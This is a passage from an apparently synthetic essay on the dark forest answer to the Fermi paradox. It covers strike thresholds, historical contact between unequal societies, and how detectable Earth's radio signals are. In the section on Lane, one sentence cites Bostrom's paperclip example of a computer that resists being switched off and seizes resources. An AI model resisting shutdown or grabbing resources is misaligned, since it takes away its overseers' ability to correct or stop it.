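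The general threshold is *m* / (*m* + *a* × (*n* − 1)), where *m* is the advantage of the best choice when nobody unseen acts, *a* is the chance of getting through a quiet step, and *n* is the number of steps after the first. The threshold is always below one half because *m* is smaller than the amount an unseen party could add or take away. The table gives the threshold for striking the known aggressor.

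| Steps after the first | Threshold | Threshold if nobody unseen would help |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
| 6 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| 200 | 0.039 | 0.474 |

The threshold falls to 0.039 only because unseen helpers might exist. Over 200 steps, striking gains only about 7 steps, because a civilization with a 10 percent chance of dying in each quiet step rarely lasts long. A perfect protector could add about 179 steps. If such protectors are impossible, the threshold is about 0.47. The threshold is also higher if unseen parties are too far away to respond soon. With six later steps, it rises from 0.398 to 0.768 if no response can arrive before the fifth step.

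The theorem doesn't recommend any course of action. It limits advice to collaborate or wait just as it limits advice to strike, and a probability above the threshold doesn't make striking wrong. Someone with a definite view of how unseen parties would behave can still include it in the calculation and reach a decision. The theorem also doesn't apply to a civilization that knows every alternative would be fatal. But it refutes the claim that facts about two civilizations are enough to show that one should destroy the other. Ten of the sixteen analyses Dam examined assume that the list of players is complete, including Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis's game and Kuusela and Roy's. Ou's theorem makes the same assumption.

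Dam also gives an example in which being seen helps the attacker, contrary to what Korhonen and Yu expect. A strong predator that nobody has detected is about to attack. By striking, its intended victim reveals itself to a weak predator, which attacks first and probably fails. The strong predator is now less sure of finding its victim alive, so it uses its only attack elsewhere. On average, the victim is alive at the start of 4.87 of the seven steps, compared with 1.97 if it does nothing. The example is contrived and doesn't establish how often this would happen, but it shows that possible witnesses aren't always a reason for restraint.

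### Would every civilization hide?

To explain the silence, the dark forest argument has to account for every civilization that astronomers would otherwise have noticed. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) use the term "monocultural fallacy" for the mistake of applying a motive that might suit one culture to all cultures throughout history. They credit the point to Michael Hart, who observed that a lack of interest in travel might explain why the inhabitants of one planet stayed at home in 600,000 BC, but not why everybody always did. The astrophysicist Moiya McTier told Andrews that even cultures on Earth don't behave so uniformly.

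The required uniformity is extreme. If the galaxy held 10,000 civilizations, each would need about a 99.993 percent chance of hiding to give even odds that all of them did. However, astronomers would also have to detect the ones that didn't hide. Suppose one civilization in a hundred broadcasts by radio, but astronomers have had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of detecting each one. They would then expect to have found 0.1 civilizations, so hearing nothing would not be surprising. The objection is therefore much stronger for activities that would be visible from far away, such as settling the whole galaxy, than for ordinary broadcasting.

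Defenders of the dark forest argument can also answer that it doesn't require every civilization to be afraid, because hostile ones would destroy the bold and the careless. One hostile civilization might be enough: the planetary scientist Ian Crawford, also speaking to Andrews, describes a "nightmare scenario" in which a single civilization long ago decided to destroy every planet where it found life or technology. That would explain the silence, but there is no other evidence for a civilization that destroys life across the galaxy. A destroyed civilization's signals would also keep travelling, so astronomers might still detect some of them.

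Smith asks who would do the killing if everyone were hiding. He also doubts that hiding would work, because space is mostly transparent. Astronomers are already considering using the Sun's gravity as a lens, which might reveal mountains and oceans on planets around other stars. Hostile civilizations with better instruments could check every star and destroy any life they found, and our survival suggests that none has done so.

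Light's travel time weakens this last point. An observer 1,000 light-years away sees the Earth of 1,000 years ago, with no sign of modern technology. But Korhonen notes that a hostile civilization a billion years old would have had time to leave automated weapons in most planetary systems. Letting a target develop technology before attacking it would be a poor strategy. So Earth's survival is fairly good evidence against an ancient exterminator that destroys all life, but much weaker evidence against one that waits for radio signals.

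The philosopher Tony Milligan (2024), in *Is the universe really a 'dark forest' full of hostile aliens*, objects to the comparison with a forest. Real forests are noisy places where species evolve together and depend on one another, as flowers depend on birds for pollination. The dark forest argument uses only the competitive part of Darwin's theory, and nobody has evidence of competition between civilizations. Milligan is right about the evidence, but birds and flowers adapted to each other through constant contact, which civilizations light years apart would not have. His example therefore weakens Liu's analogy but gives little reason to expect civilizations to cooperate.

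### Civilizations that expand

In some models, at least a few civilizations would neither hide nor stay at home. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, call a civilization loud if it expands fast, lasts long and visibly changes the space it controls. If evolution must get through several very unlikely steps to produce a technological species, most such species should appear much later than we did, on planets whose stars outlive the Sun. Hanson and colleagues propose that we appeared early because species like ours can arise only in places loud civilizations haven't reached, and those civilizations will eventually fill the universe.

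Hanson and colleagues estimate that loud, expanding civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume. They base this on the history of life on Earth, our date of arrival and the absence of visible alien regions in the sky. Our descendants might meet such a civilization 200 million to 2 billion years from now. The sky can still look empty if these civilizations are far away and expand at a large fraction of the speed of light, because the light from their borders would reach us only shortly before they do.

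The model poses a problem for the dark forest argument because loud civilizations presumably begin as quiet ones. If quiet civilizations were common and even a small share became loud, loud ones would be too common to fit what we see. The table shows how small that share must be, assuming quiet civilizations last a million years on average.

| To expect at least one other quiet civilization | Share that becomes loud must be below about |
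|---|---|
| Anywhere its light could have reached us | 1 in 1,000 |
| In our galaxy at any time | 1 in 10,000 |
| In our galaxy now | 1 in 10 million |

A galaxy with thousands of hidden hunters would require a far smaller share still. Fear might discourage expansion, and killers might destroy those who try it. But *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* finds a strong motive to hide for near-light-speed travellers, not for civilizations that have spread over many stars and would be hard to destroy. Hanson and colleagues' figures also depend on disputable assumptions, including that humanity arrived at a typical time for a civilization that might become loud.

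Expansion might also be hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that machines could spread between the stars without building a visible empire. It still rejects hidden machines as a complete explanation of the silence, because every old civilization and probe would have to avoid both detection and any large-scale use of resources. It argues that a simpler explanation is that no old wave of expansion has reached us. In the simulations in *Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (2024), even dominant civilizations left large gaps between their colonies, where small civilizations survived. Humanity's survival is therefore weak evidence that no powerful civilization exists.

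### Simpler explanations of the silence

The silence may need no special explanation. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that people expect other civilizations because they multiply single best guesses and ignore how uncertain each guess is. In their toy example, the chance that a civilization arises around a star is the product of nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2. With a best guess of 0.1 for each, the chance is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilizations and almost no chance of being empty. But if a computer repeatedly picks all nine factors at random from that range, the galaxy is empty about 21 percent of the time, because a few low values make the product tiny.

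Sandberg and colleagues use realistic ranges for the factors in the Drake equation and find a 52 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy, before taking the silence into account. The silence raises this to between 53 and 99.6 percent. The chance that we are alone in the observable universe rises from 38 percent to between 39 and 85 percent. Much of the uncertainty comes from estimates of how likely life is to begin, which could be off by many powers of ten, so these figures depend on how the researchers chose to represent ignorance.

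The highest estimates of the chance that the galaxy is empty assume that other civilizations would have settled it, which a believer in the dark forest can deny. Failing to find radio signals from nearby stars raises that chance by only a few percentage points. But if the chance was about even to begin with, hearing nothing is no reason to infer that the galaxy is full of frightened civilizations.

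Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, also favours the view that technological civilizations are rare. Under optimistic assumptions, about ten billion technological species would have arisen in the galaxy's history, and it would be odd if none had ever interfered with life on Earth. Crawford thinks so many civilizations could have left so little evidence only if they were deliberately hiding, which he finds unlikely because they would all have to follow the same rules.

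Crawford also proposes a test. Mining, abandoned spacecraft and the wreckage of large structures would produce microscopic debris, some of which would drift between the stars and settle on the Moon. Even civilizations that were hiding might be unable to prevent this. Grains of artificial alloy in lunar soil would be evidence of past spacefaring civilizations. Careful searches that found none would help limit how many there have been, but neither result would show whether those civilizations were hostile or afraid.

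Other explanations allow for many civilizations and account for the silence without assuming that any of them are afraid. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, suggest that civilizations cannot sustain exponential growth, which contradicts Liu's axiom of continual expansion. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) considers whether technology has fairly modest limits, in which case civilizations would never build anything we could easily detect and would have less reason to explore. Such limits would probably make interstellar attacks harder too. Milligan adds that other civilizations may be too far away, or that we may be listening in the wrong way.

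### The remaining case for silence

Sending a message could be dangerous even if hostile civilizations aren't the reason for the silence. One hostile civilization near the target could be enough for a disaster, whether the rest of the galaxy is empty or friendly.

The objections to striking don't show that hiding is a mistake. The one about witnesses supports hiding, because attackers and broadcasters both risk revealing themselves to civilizations they haven't detected. Yu can therefore reject attack and still recommend concealment. Korhonen's more relaxed view of messaging assumes that attackers calculate their risks and can be hurt, so it doesn't cover fanatical or invulnerable ones. But the case for silence is weaker than Liu's argument suggests, because an undetected listener might help rather than attack.

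The critics make contact look less dangerous, because if peaceful strangers show restraint, only hostile ones are a threat. In the earlier example, that lowered the danger enough for someone who goes by expected value to accept it, but not for someone more risk-averse. Whether to stay silent then depends on how many strangers are hostile and how cautious people want to be.

People can choose silence on these grounds without believing in the dark forest. Milligan describes a first-contact protocol that the astrobiologists Kelly Smith and John Traphagan proposed in 2020. It advises, "First, do nothing." Smith and Traphagan accept that the aliens might be benevolent, but think a reply would risk too much.

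## What evidence is there about how a more capable stranger would behave?

Nobody has observed an extraterrestrial civilization dealing with a weaker one, so any estimate of the probability of harm has to rest on indirect evidence. This evidence comes from how humans behaved when they were the stronger party and from arguments about what a civilization that lasted long enough to meet us would want.

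Odds make it easy to calculate how much such evidence should count. A 5 percent chance of disaster means odds of 1 to 19. If a fact is twice as likely to hold when contact would be disastrous as when it would not, learning it doubles the odds to 2 to 19, or about 9.5 percent. The break-even probability in the running example is 9 percent, so someone who goes by expected value would switch from accepting contact to refusing it. Someone who started with a probability of one in a thousand would still accept it.

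### The depopulation of the Americas

Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, combined 119 regional estimates to calculate the population of the Americas before Columbus. Their central figure is 60.5 million, and the middle half of their results lies between 44.8 and 78.2 million. By 1600 the population had fallen 90 percent, to about 6 million. Koch and colleagues describe the difference as 54.5 million deaths, but a difference between populations a century apart also includes children who were never born because adults had died, fled or gone to the mines.

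Nobody counted the population in 1492, and the size of the loss depends on the starting figure. Livi Bacci (2003), in *Las múltiples causas de la catástrofe*, notes that estimates run from 8.4 million to 112.6 million. Genetic evidence supports a severe decline but cannot show exactly how large it was. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* describes a study of DNA inherited through the mother, in which the "effective" number of women, a measure of genetic diversity rather than a headcount, fell by about half when Europeans arrived.

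Koch and colleagues think epidemics caused most of the deaths. Smallpox, measles, influenza and other diseases reached people who had no immunity to them, and a new disease often killed about 30 percent of a population. Eight such epidemics in a row, with no recovery between them, would leave 0.7⁸, or about 6 percent, of the original population, so disease alone could explain a 90 percent loss. But the 90 percent figure isn't evidence that disease alone was responsible, because it comes from subtracting one population from another and so includes losses from every cause.

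Comparing places separates the causes of depopulation better. Livi-Bacci's *The Depopulation of Hispanic America after the Conquest* (2006) points out that the Taíno of the Caribbean were close to extinction before smallpox reached their islands in 1518, while the Guaraní of Paraguay flourished despite repeated epidemics. In Peru, civil wars did the most damage during the first two decades of Spanish rule. The Taíno may still have suffered from other new infections, since Koch and colleagues date the first outbreak on Hispaniola to 1497.

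In his 2003 article, Livi Bacci also estimates how much harm the conquerors could do just by taking food and labour. Suppose that in 1502 Hispaniola had 3,000 Spaniards and 150,000 Taíno, who grew only as much food as they needed. If each Spaniard consumed three times as much as a Taíno, the Spaniards would have used up food for 9,000 people. They also sent about 12,000 men to dig for gold, whom others had to feed. Once the labourers had eaten, everyone else would have lost about 18 percent of their food. (Livi Bacci gives 36 percent, but his formula counts some of the food twice.) People with no surplus could hardly survive that for long. In Mexico in 1570, feeding 20,000 Europeans would have taken only about 2 percent of the food of an indigenous population of 3.3 million, which did produce a surplus. Livi Bacci calls these examples theoretical and accepts that disease was the main cause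 of the population decline in much of the continent.

Conquest also made disease deadlier, because hungry, displaced or overworked people are more likely to die of an infection. When everyone falls ill at once, nobody is left to bring food or look after the children. Origins' *Early American Contagions* notes that Union soldiers in the American Civil War suffered 40 percent mortality from smallpox, although the disease was not new to them.

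### Epidemics after contact in Amazonia

More recent encounters left better records. *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) compiles accounts of 117 epidemics in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008. The epidemics killed more than 11,000 people, and measles, influenza and malaria accounted for three quarters of the cases. An epidemic killed 25 percent of the population on average, with a median of 18 percent and a range from less than 1 percent to 97 percent.

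These figures are death rates per recorded epidemic, not per contact. The sample leaves out contacts that caused no epidemic, which makes contact look more dangerous than it was. It also leaves out groups that died before anyone wrote about them, which has the opposite effect. Many societies had several epidemics, on average about seven years apart, and two epidemics that each kill 25 percent leave about 56 percent of the original population.

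Mortality fell over time, from 24 percent for contacts made in 1963 to a predicted 10 percent for a contact in 2015, according to the researchers' model. Only four of the epidemics occurred after 2000, all with mortality below 5 percent, so the evidence for recent years is encouraging but limited.

Kim Hill, one of the three researchers, was present soon after several first contacts. When a band of 25 Northern Ache in Paraguay made contact in 1978, missionaries and anthropologists gave them antibiotics and food, and one person died. Among the Yora of Peru, missionaries provided good care for up to six months and then went on leave, and dozens of people died within a few weeks. These are one man's observations, but the difference is large, and the obvious explanation is that much the same diseases killed far fewer people while the stronger side was providing care. Disaster was therefore not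 inevitable despite the difference in power, but preventing it took sustained care as well as good intentions.

### Brazil's policy of leaving people alone

Brazil, the stronger side in its encounters with isolated indigenous groups, has practised extreme caution since 1987. Before then, FUNAI, its agency for indigenous affairs, often contacted these groups to clear the way for roads and dams. *Isolated groups*, published by Indigenous Peoples in Brazil, describes some of the results of those contacts.

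| People | Before | After | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panará, contacted in 1973 for a highway | 400 | 87 | 78% |
| Waimiri Atroari, contacted for another highway | about 3,000 | 500 | 83% |
| Cinta-Larga, between the 1960s and 1986 | about 5,000 | no more than 1,000 | at least 80% |

At a meeting in June 1987, contact specialists from FUNAI, Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, decided to approach isolated groups only if those groups were at risk. Sydney Possuelo organized the meeting and then ran the new policy. In Survival International's *Uncontacted tribes*, he questions whether knowing that people exist is reason enough to contact them when they are at peace.

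FUNAI now has 115 records of isolated groups, and the state has confirmed 29 of them, according to *Brasil tem 115 registros de povos indígenas isolados* (Oliveira, 2026). Officials watch the forest by satellite, search for traces on the ground without meeting anyone, keep outsiders away, and let the isolated people decide whether to make contact. In November 2026, about 20 Awá people came out near a village in Maranhão state. They apparently asked a government team for yams and took them back into the forest, according to *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous people in Brazil raises concerns over safety* (ABC News, 2026). The government sent health workers to the area and repeated that it does not encourage contact.

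Critics of the policy say it only delays inevitable contact. Márcio Santilli, a former president of FUNAI, accepted in Scientific American that Brazil is "buying time", but said time was central to softening the effects of contact. His argument again relies on the value of waiting, which depends on whether delay is safe.

Walker, Kesler and Hill (2016), in *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?*, argue that a well-organized contact would probably lead to fewer deaths than leaving small isolated groups alone. They used satellite images to measure the gardens and villages of eight isolated groups over 10 to 14 years. One group, of about 400 people, was growing. The other seven had fewer than 120 people each and showed no sizable growth. Groups that small can die out through bad luck, and loggers, miners and drug traffickers were already bringing violence and disease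 to the region.

They recommend contact only if a population isn't growing and a government can provide medical care for years. Cleared land is an indirect measure of population, since people under pressure may farm less and hunt more. A small group that isn't growing also isn't necessarily dying out. Survival International, which campaigns for indigenous peoples' rights, counts at least 196 uncontacted groups worldwide. It warns that almost half could be wiped out within ten years, according to Mongabay's *Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples* (2025). The secretary of an international working group on isolated peoples told Mongabay that he didn't have enough information to endorse that claim. Survival recommends protecting the groups' land and keeping outsiders off it.

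Walker and Hill called for "controlled contact" in *Science* in 2015. *Isolated tribes* (2015), a letter in the same journal, replied that it is implausible that contact would go to plan with no deaths, and that oil companies, loggers and governments would exploit the process to reach the land. FUNAI also rejected the proposal and, in a letter Griffin quotes, recalled the population losses of the 1970s and 1980s. Walker and Hill have a good case where outsiders are already reaching a group and doctors are ready to stay, but the deaths among the Yora are a reason to doubt that the doctors would stay.

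Brazil's policy of not contacting isolated tribes is evidence that a powerful society can restrain itself towards a weaker one, even when it would profit from exploiting it. But Brazil adopted the policy after almost five centuries of disastrous contact, and illegal loggers ignore it. A civilization whose laws protected us might also have members who broke them. The policy should therefore lower our estimate of the odds of disaster only slightly.

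In an encounter with extraterrestrials, humans would probably be in the position of the Awá. Glenn Shepard, an anthropologist whom Oliveira interviewed, describes isolation as self-defence against violence, epidemics and invasion. Some groups have avoided everyone since the rubber boom of about a century ago, when rubber barons enslaved and killed Amazonian peoples. Unlike us, they had direct experience of the strangers they were avoiding. A civilization with a policy like Brazil's might also be waiting for us to make the first move, and it could take a deliberate message from us as a decision to end our isolation.

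### How far the analogy reaches

In 1991 and 1992, NASA sponsored workshops on how society would react to the detection of an extraterrestrial signal. *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* (Wright, Haramia and Swiney, 2022) quotes the resulting Billingham report, which warned against relying heavily on historical analogies because many encounters between human societies had benefited both sides and "there are no historic events that are exactly analogous to an ETI detection". The warning was about predicting human reactions. It applies more strongly to predicting how extraterrestrials would behave, since historical encounters are at least evidence about humans.

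The conquest of Hispaniola is a poor guide to what would follow an exchange of signals. The Spanish could cross the Atlantic in weeks, and they wanted land to settle and people to work it. Nobody can seize land or workers by radio, and Bracewell's point about manufacturing suggests that a civilization able to travel between stars would have little use for our civilization. Hispaniola would be a better guide if visitors arrived in person, because they would have shown that they could make the trip and that something here was worth it to them.

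Disease was probably the largest killer in the record, but it is the part of the analogy that applies least to extraterrestrials. Smallpox spread from Europeans to Native Americans because both were human. A radio signal carries no germs, and even visitors might carry none that could infect us. We therefore can't use the 90 percent loss in the Americas or the 25 percent average in Amazonia to estimate what extraterrestrials would do. But the epidemics still show that a stronger party can cause a catastrophe it neither intended nor understood.

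Another problem is that people who compare contact to Columbus's arrival have picked one of the worst encounters in history. To estimate how often meetings between unequal societies end badly, they would need a list that also included the uneventful and profitable ones. Even a complete list would cover only one species. Many of the encounters in the Americas also involved the same empires and diseases, so the dozens of societies ruined there are not independent evidence of how powerful strangers behave.

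The history of contact between human societies seems to justify at most doubling our estimate of the odds of disaster from radio contact. People who assume that only a hostile civilization could harm us should give this history more weight, because much of the harm in the Americas and Amazonia did not require hostility.

### Would only peaceful civilizations survive?

The astronomer Carl Sagan argued that advanced civilizations would probably be benign. As Brin recounts, Sagan thought that humanity, like other species, must either grow up or destroy itself in a nuclear war. Species that stayed aggressive would wipe themselves out, leaving the peaceful ones for us to meet.

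Suppose that half of all new technological civilizations are aggressive, and that 10 percent of these survive for a long time, compared with 50 percent of the peaceful ones. Out of 1,000 civilizations, 50 aggressive and 250 peaceful ones would survive, so the aggressive share would fall from a half to a sixth. The odds that a civilization is aggressive would fall fivefold because peaceful ones are five times as likely to survive. Nobody knows the real ratio of survival rates. Humans, the only technological species we can observe, have had nuclear weapons for about 80 years without giving up war or destroying themselves, which is too short a time to tell us much.

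The argument also assumes that a species that stops killing its own members will stop killing others. A civilization might end its internal wars because one state conquered all the rest, or because its members learned to save their violence for outsiders. Attacking a planet many light years away might be much less likely to destroy the attacker than a nuclear war at home. Many of the civilizations that avoid destroying themselves, and so pass Sagan's filter, would then still be dangerous to us.

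Sagan also expected peaceful civilizations to lose interest in expanding. Brin replies that rabbits are unaggressive but expand readily. He adds that if even a few members of a species settle new worlds, their descendants will inherit the tendency to settle and will spread further. A peaceful civilization could therefore still expand and harm us by accident.

Sagan's argument might justify halving the estimated odds of a deliberate attack, but it does little to lower the estimated odds of an accident and doesn't address attacks made out of fear.

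### Would almost any aim lead to conflict?

Lane reaches a gloomier view in *Self-Preservation and Information* by asking what an intelligence would need, whatever its goals. An intelligence can achieve nearly any goal more easily if it continues to exist and has resources. Bostrom's well-known example is a computer programmed to make paper clips. It would resist being switched off, because then there would be fewer paper clips, and it would try to control as much matter as possible to make more. Researchers can look for such behaviour in current AI systems, but they have no way to test for it in extraterrestrials.

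Lane applies this reasoning to advanced civilizations. The worst threats to their survival would probably come from other civilizations, so they would have a reason to remove potential rivals. Their long lives might make them more cautious, and a danger a million years away could matter to them as much as one a century away matters to us. Lane also doubts they would feel much empathy for us, because empathy evolves in dealings with one's own kind.

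The need for resources is a much weaker motive for attack. Like Bracewell, Lane thinks an advanced civilization could supply itself more easily at home. But information is easy to send, and a civilization can't always produce it for itself. Inhabited planets would be rich sources of information, so a stranger might have good reason to study us and keep us alive. Destroying us would remove a possible threat, but also much of the information that made Earth worth visiting.

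Critics of the dark forest argument point out that an attack could provoke retaliation or reveal the attacker to others, so a civilization that cared only about its own survival might have a reason to remove a threat and still decide against it. As evidence of how states think, Lane cites a 2001 remark by the American vice president Dick Cheney. Cheney said that if there was a 1 percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain. The remark shows that a leader can reason this way about a specific, known enemy, but it is much weaker evidence of how a civilization would treat a planet that had never threatened it.

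Lane's argument is a good reason not to assume that intelligence makes a civilization kind. Anyone who put the chance of an attack near zero because of that assumption should raise their estimate, perhaps to a few percent. But Lane's case for removing rivals relies on the same reasoning as the dark forest argument, so people who have already allowed for attacks out of fear would be counting the same danger twice if they raised their estimate much.

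## How much do transmitting, replying and listening change the risk?

People can change the chance that an alien intelligence notices Earth, but not how it would behave. As with the expected cost of a message, the only risk that matters is the risk added by transmitting, replying or listening.

### How far a signal carries

Haqq-Misra and colleagues work out the volume of space that a signal covers from the transmitter's power, beam width, bandwidth and time on air. A radio signal is a quarter as strong at twice the distance, so a transmitter needs four times the power to reach twice as far. A dish can also extend its range by concentrating its power into a narrow beam. Its gain, G, is how many times stronger the signal is inside the beam than it would be if the dish sent it equally in all directions. Bandwidth, B, is the spread of frequencies that the signal occupies. A receiver picks up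 noise at every frequency it listens to, so a pure tone stands out much better than the same power spread over a wide band. If P is the power and ν the frequency of the broadcast, the range is proportional to

√(P × G / (B × ν))

Time on air doesn't affect this range, but a transmitter that runs for longer can point in more directions and gives listeners more time to notice it. The volume covered is proportional to T × range³ / G, where T is the fraction of the time the transmitter is on and G is its gain. Raising the gain a hundredfold extends the range tenfold, but the volume grows only tenfold because the narrower beam misses more of the sky.

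Senders have to choose between a signal that can be detected far away and one that carries a lot of information. A pure tone can be detected across the galaxy but conveys little except that somebody has a transmitter. Pictures and music need more bandwidth, so they fade into the noise at a much shorter distance.

The table gives ranges in light years. For the 2013 estimates, Haqq-Misra and colleagues assumed a listener with one square kilometre of dishes. For the 2025 estimates, in *Earth Detecting Earth*, Sheikh, Huston and colleagues assumed a listener with the best instruments that humans have or are developing.

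| Signal | One square kilometre of dishes (2013) | Best human instruments (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Arecibo's narrowband radar | 200,000 | 12,000 |
| NASA's Deep Space Network | – | 65 |
| Carrier wave of one television station | 50 | – |
| Nitrogen dioxide pollution | – | 5.7 |
| High-bandwidth message from a large radar dish | 4.5 | – |
| Mobile phone networks | – | 4 |
| City lights | – | 0.036 |

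A carrier wave is the steady tone that carries a station's picture and sound. The two radar figures differ partly because the 2025 receiver's dishes have a total area of only about a thirtieth of a square kilometre. The 4.5 light-year figure is right for the Goldstone radar in California. Haqq-Misra and colleagues also give it for Arecibo, but their own formula gives about 14 light years.

The Arecibo telescope collapsed in December 2020 (*The Last Arecibo Message*, 2024), but the signals it sent are still travelling. The longest range estimates may be too high, because they assume that a single-frequency signal does not spread into other frequencies. *Something is interfering with alien radio signals in space, new paper claims* (Wild, 2026) describes research suggesting that plasma from a star can alter radio signals from its planets, and the Sun's plasma could do the same to ours.

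### What Earth gives away now

Airports may make Earth more visible than the table suggests. Haqq-Misra and colleagues left out civilian air traffic radar as too weak, and Sheikh and colleagues judged that airport and military radar would be no easier to detect than the Deep Space Network. Ramiro Caisse Saide and Michael Garrett of the University of Manchester instead simulated the combined signal from the world's airports. According to the Royal Astronomical Society's *How airports like Heathrow and Gatwick could help aliens spot Earth*, their preliminary results put the signal's power at 2 × 10¹⁵ watts, enough for a telescope like the one at Green Bank, West Virginia, to detect it from 200 light years away. That is a hundred times the effective power of Arecibo's radar, but airport radar pulses occupy a much wider band, which reduces the distance at which they can be detected. Military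 radar is weaker overall, but it sweeps the sky like a lighthouse and would look clearly artificial. Radars this strong date only from the 1950s, according to Gizmodo, so their signals have travelled about 75 light years.

NASA's Deep Space Network, the large dishes that communicate with distant spacecraft, exposes Earth to some observers far more than others. Fan, Wright and Lazio (2025), in *Detecting Extraterrestrial Civilizations That Employ an Earth-level Deep Space Network*, examined 20 years of its logs. They calculate that a telescope like the one at Green Bank could detect a typical transmission from about 23 light years away. There are 128 known star systems within that distance. The network spent 79 percent of its transmission time pointed within 5 degrees of the plane of Earth's orbit, where most spacecraft are. That strip is less than a tenth of the sky. An observer who looked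 when Earth and Mars lined up would have had a 77 percent chance of catching a transmission.

Earth could also become easier to detect. *Isolating Broadband Radio Technosignatures (BRaTs)* (2026) puts the leakage from mobile networks and radar at about 400 watts per hertz of bandwidth, and assumes that leakage rises in proportion to energy use. From about 6 light years away, Earth would now be roughly as faint as the dimmest objects in our deepest radio surveys. If leakage grew a thousandfold, Earth would look that faint from about 200 light years away.

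### Is it too late to hide?

Zaitsev, Shostak and others argue that sending messages adds little risk because radio leakage, city lights and the oxygen in the atmosphere have already revealed our presence. City lights are the weakest of these examples, because an observer with instruments like ours would have to be within 0.036 light years to see them, less than 1 percent of the distance to the nearest star.

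Oxygen is a better example. It has been building up in the atmosphere for about 2.4 billion years, so its traces in reflected sunlight have had time to reach every star in the galaxy. Detecting them takes better equipment than ours. *Why Alien Civilisations Would Struggle to Detect Our Planet* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that human methods cannot yet reliably confirm even that an Earth-mass planet exists in an Earth-like orbit around a Sun-like star. Nielsen argues that a more advanced civilization would have studied Earth's atmosphere long ago and then turned its best antennas on us.

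But oxygen is evidence of life, not technology, and it may make messages riskier. Billingham and Benford note that nobody will receive a message from Earth unless they happen to be watching the Sun when it arrives. A civilization that had noticed our oxygen would have a reason to watch. If its antennas were too small to pick up leakage, a message could be its first evidence of humans.

Leakage would make a message redundant only if whoever could receive the message could also detect the leakage. Billingham, Benford and Brin reply that a targeted beam is far easier to notice, and the 2013 estimates support this. A civilization 1,000 light years away would need 400 square kilometres of dishes to detect a television carrier wave, but only 25 square metres, or one dish less than six metres across, to detect a narrowband beam as powerful as Arecibo's aimed straight at it. Any civilization at that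 distance with a total dish area between those two figures could learn about us from the beam but not from television.

Airport radar narrows this gap considerably. If the new estimate is right, about a fifth of a square kilometre of dishes could detect it from 1,000 light years away. Brin's claim that leakage is far too weak to detect at interstellar distances therefore looks too strong, although a beam is still much easier to detect. The earliest airport radar signals also left Earth about 75 years before any message sent today.

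The cost of a large antenna does little to protect us from being detected. Shostak wrote that aliens within a few hundred light years could find us with an antenna the size of Chicago. Billingham and Benford priced it at $60 trillion, close to the world's annual output at the time. They used an area of 24,800 square kilometres, but the city covers only about 600, and an antenna that size would cost about $1.4 trillion at the same price per square kilometre. Nielsen adds that a civilization with robots and the materials of a solar system might find such a project easy. The civilizations that people fear most are therefore the most likely to have detected our leakage, or to detect it when it reaches them. A message adds more risk from civilizations closer to our own level, which are probably less able to harm us, at least for now. It could also alert an advanced civilization that never built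 a big enough antenna to detect our leakage.

Zaitsev also argues that asteroid radar is much more likely than his messages to be detected. Billingham and Benford reply that radar hits stars only by accident, while messages are aimed at them. They put the chance that a radar beam is hitting a nearby star at any given moment at less than one in 500,000, assuming that Arecibo sends narrowband signals for an hour a year. An hour a year is too low for radar as a whole. In *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (2026), one astronomer reports sending more than 85 hours of narrowband signals over about 20 years. Radar astronomers have also detected over 1,000 asteroids since 1990, nearly always with such signals.

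Their conclusion still holds for nearby stars. Arecibo's gain of about 100 million implies that its beam covered roughly a hundred-millionth of the sky. A thousand beams in random directions would have about a 2 percent chance of hitting any of the 2,000 or so Sun-like stars within 100 light years. There are roughly a thousand times as many such stars within 1,000 light years, so the same beams would hit about 20. The true number is probably higher, since a radar follows each asteroid across the sky. Some distant stars will therefore receive strong signals from Earth whether or not people decide to send messages, but each will receive them only briefly.

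The messages sent so far may be easier to detect than Billingham and Benford suggest. They calculated how far away a listener could receive the slower version of Zaitsev's first Cosmic Call, which he aimed at stars 32 to 70 light years away.

| Receiver | Could read the message | Could detect its energy |
|---|---|---|
| A dish like Zaitsev's own | 3 light years | 108 light years |
| An array like the planned Square Kilometre Array | 19 light years | 648 light years |

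Billingham and Benford's doubts about the content are justified, but every target was close enough for a dish like Zaitsev's to detect the signal's energy if it was pointing at the Sun at the right time. To do so, a listener would add up the signal over four hours, which would destroy the content but leave a pulse that might look artificial and so reveal our presence.

A serious attempt to attract attention would add much more risk than a few hours of transmission, and it would be expensive. Billingham and Benford estimate that a beacon with a range of 1,000 light years would cost $1.2 billion if it sent short pulses and $6.8 billion if it ran continuously. They say astronomers could build an array to search the whole galaxy for beacons for about $2 billion. Zaitsev argues in *Sending and Searching for Interstellar Messages* (2007) that searching makes sense only if somebody is sending. That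 is a good reason for somebody in the galaxy to transmit, though not necessarily for us to go first.

### The cost of going silent

Declining to send messages means giving up little beyond some research, some public education and the chance of a friendly reply. Eliminating radio leakage would be far more disruptive, because airports would have to track aircraft without their present radar and space agencies could no longer command distant spacecraft.

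Astronomers would also lose their asteroid radar. Haqq-Misra and colleagues report that surveys have found little risk of an impact large enough to end civilization for at least several centuries, but the radar helps to identify smaller asteroids, which could still devastate a region.

These sacrifices would not affect signals already sent. If Earth went silent tomorrow, our radio signals would still begin reaching a star 150 light years away in about 50 years, and would keep passing it for a century. Silence would reduce the risk but not remove it, by shortening the period in which somebody there could notice us.

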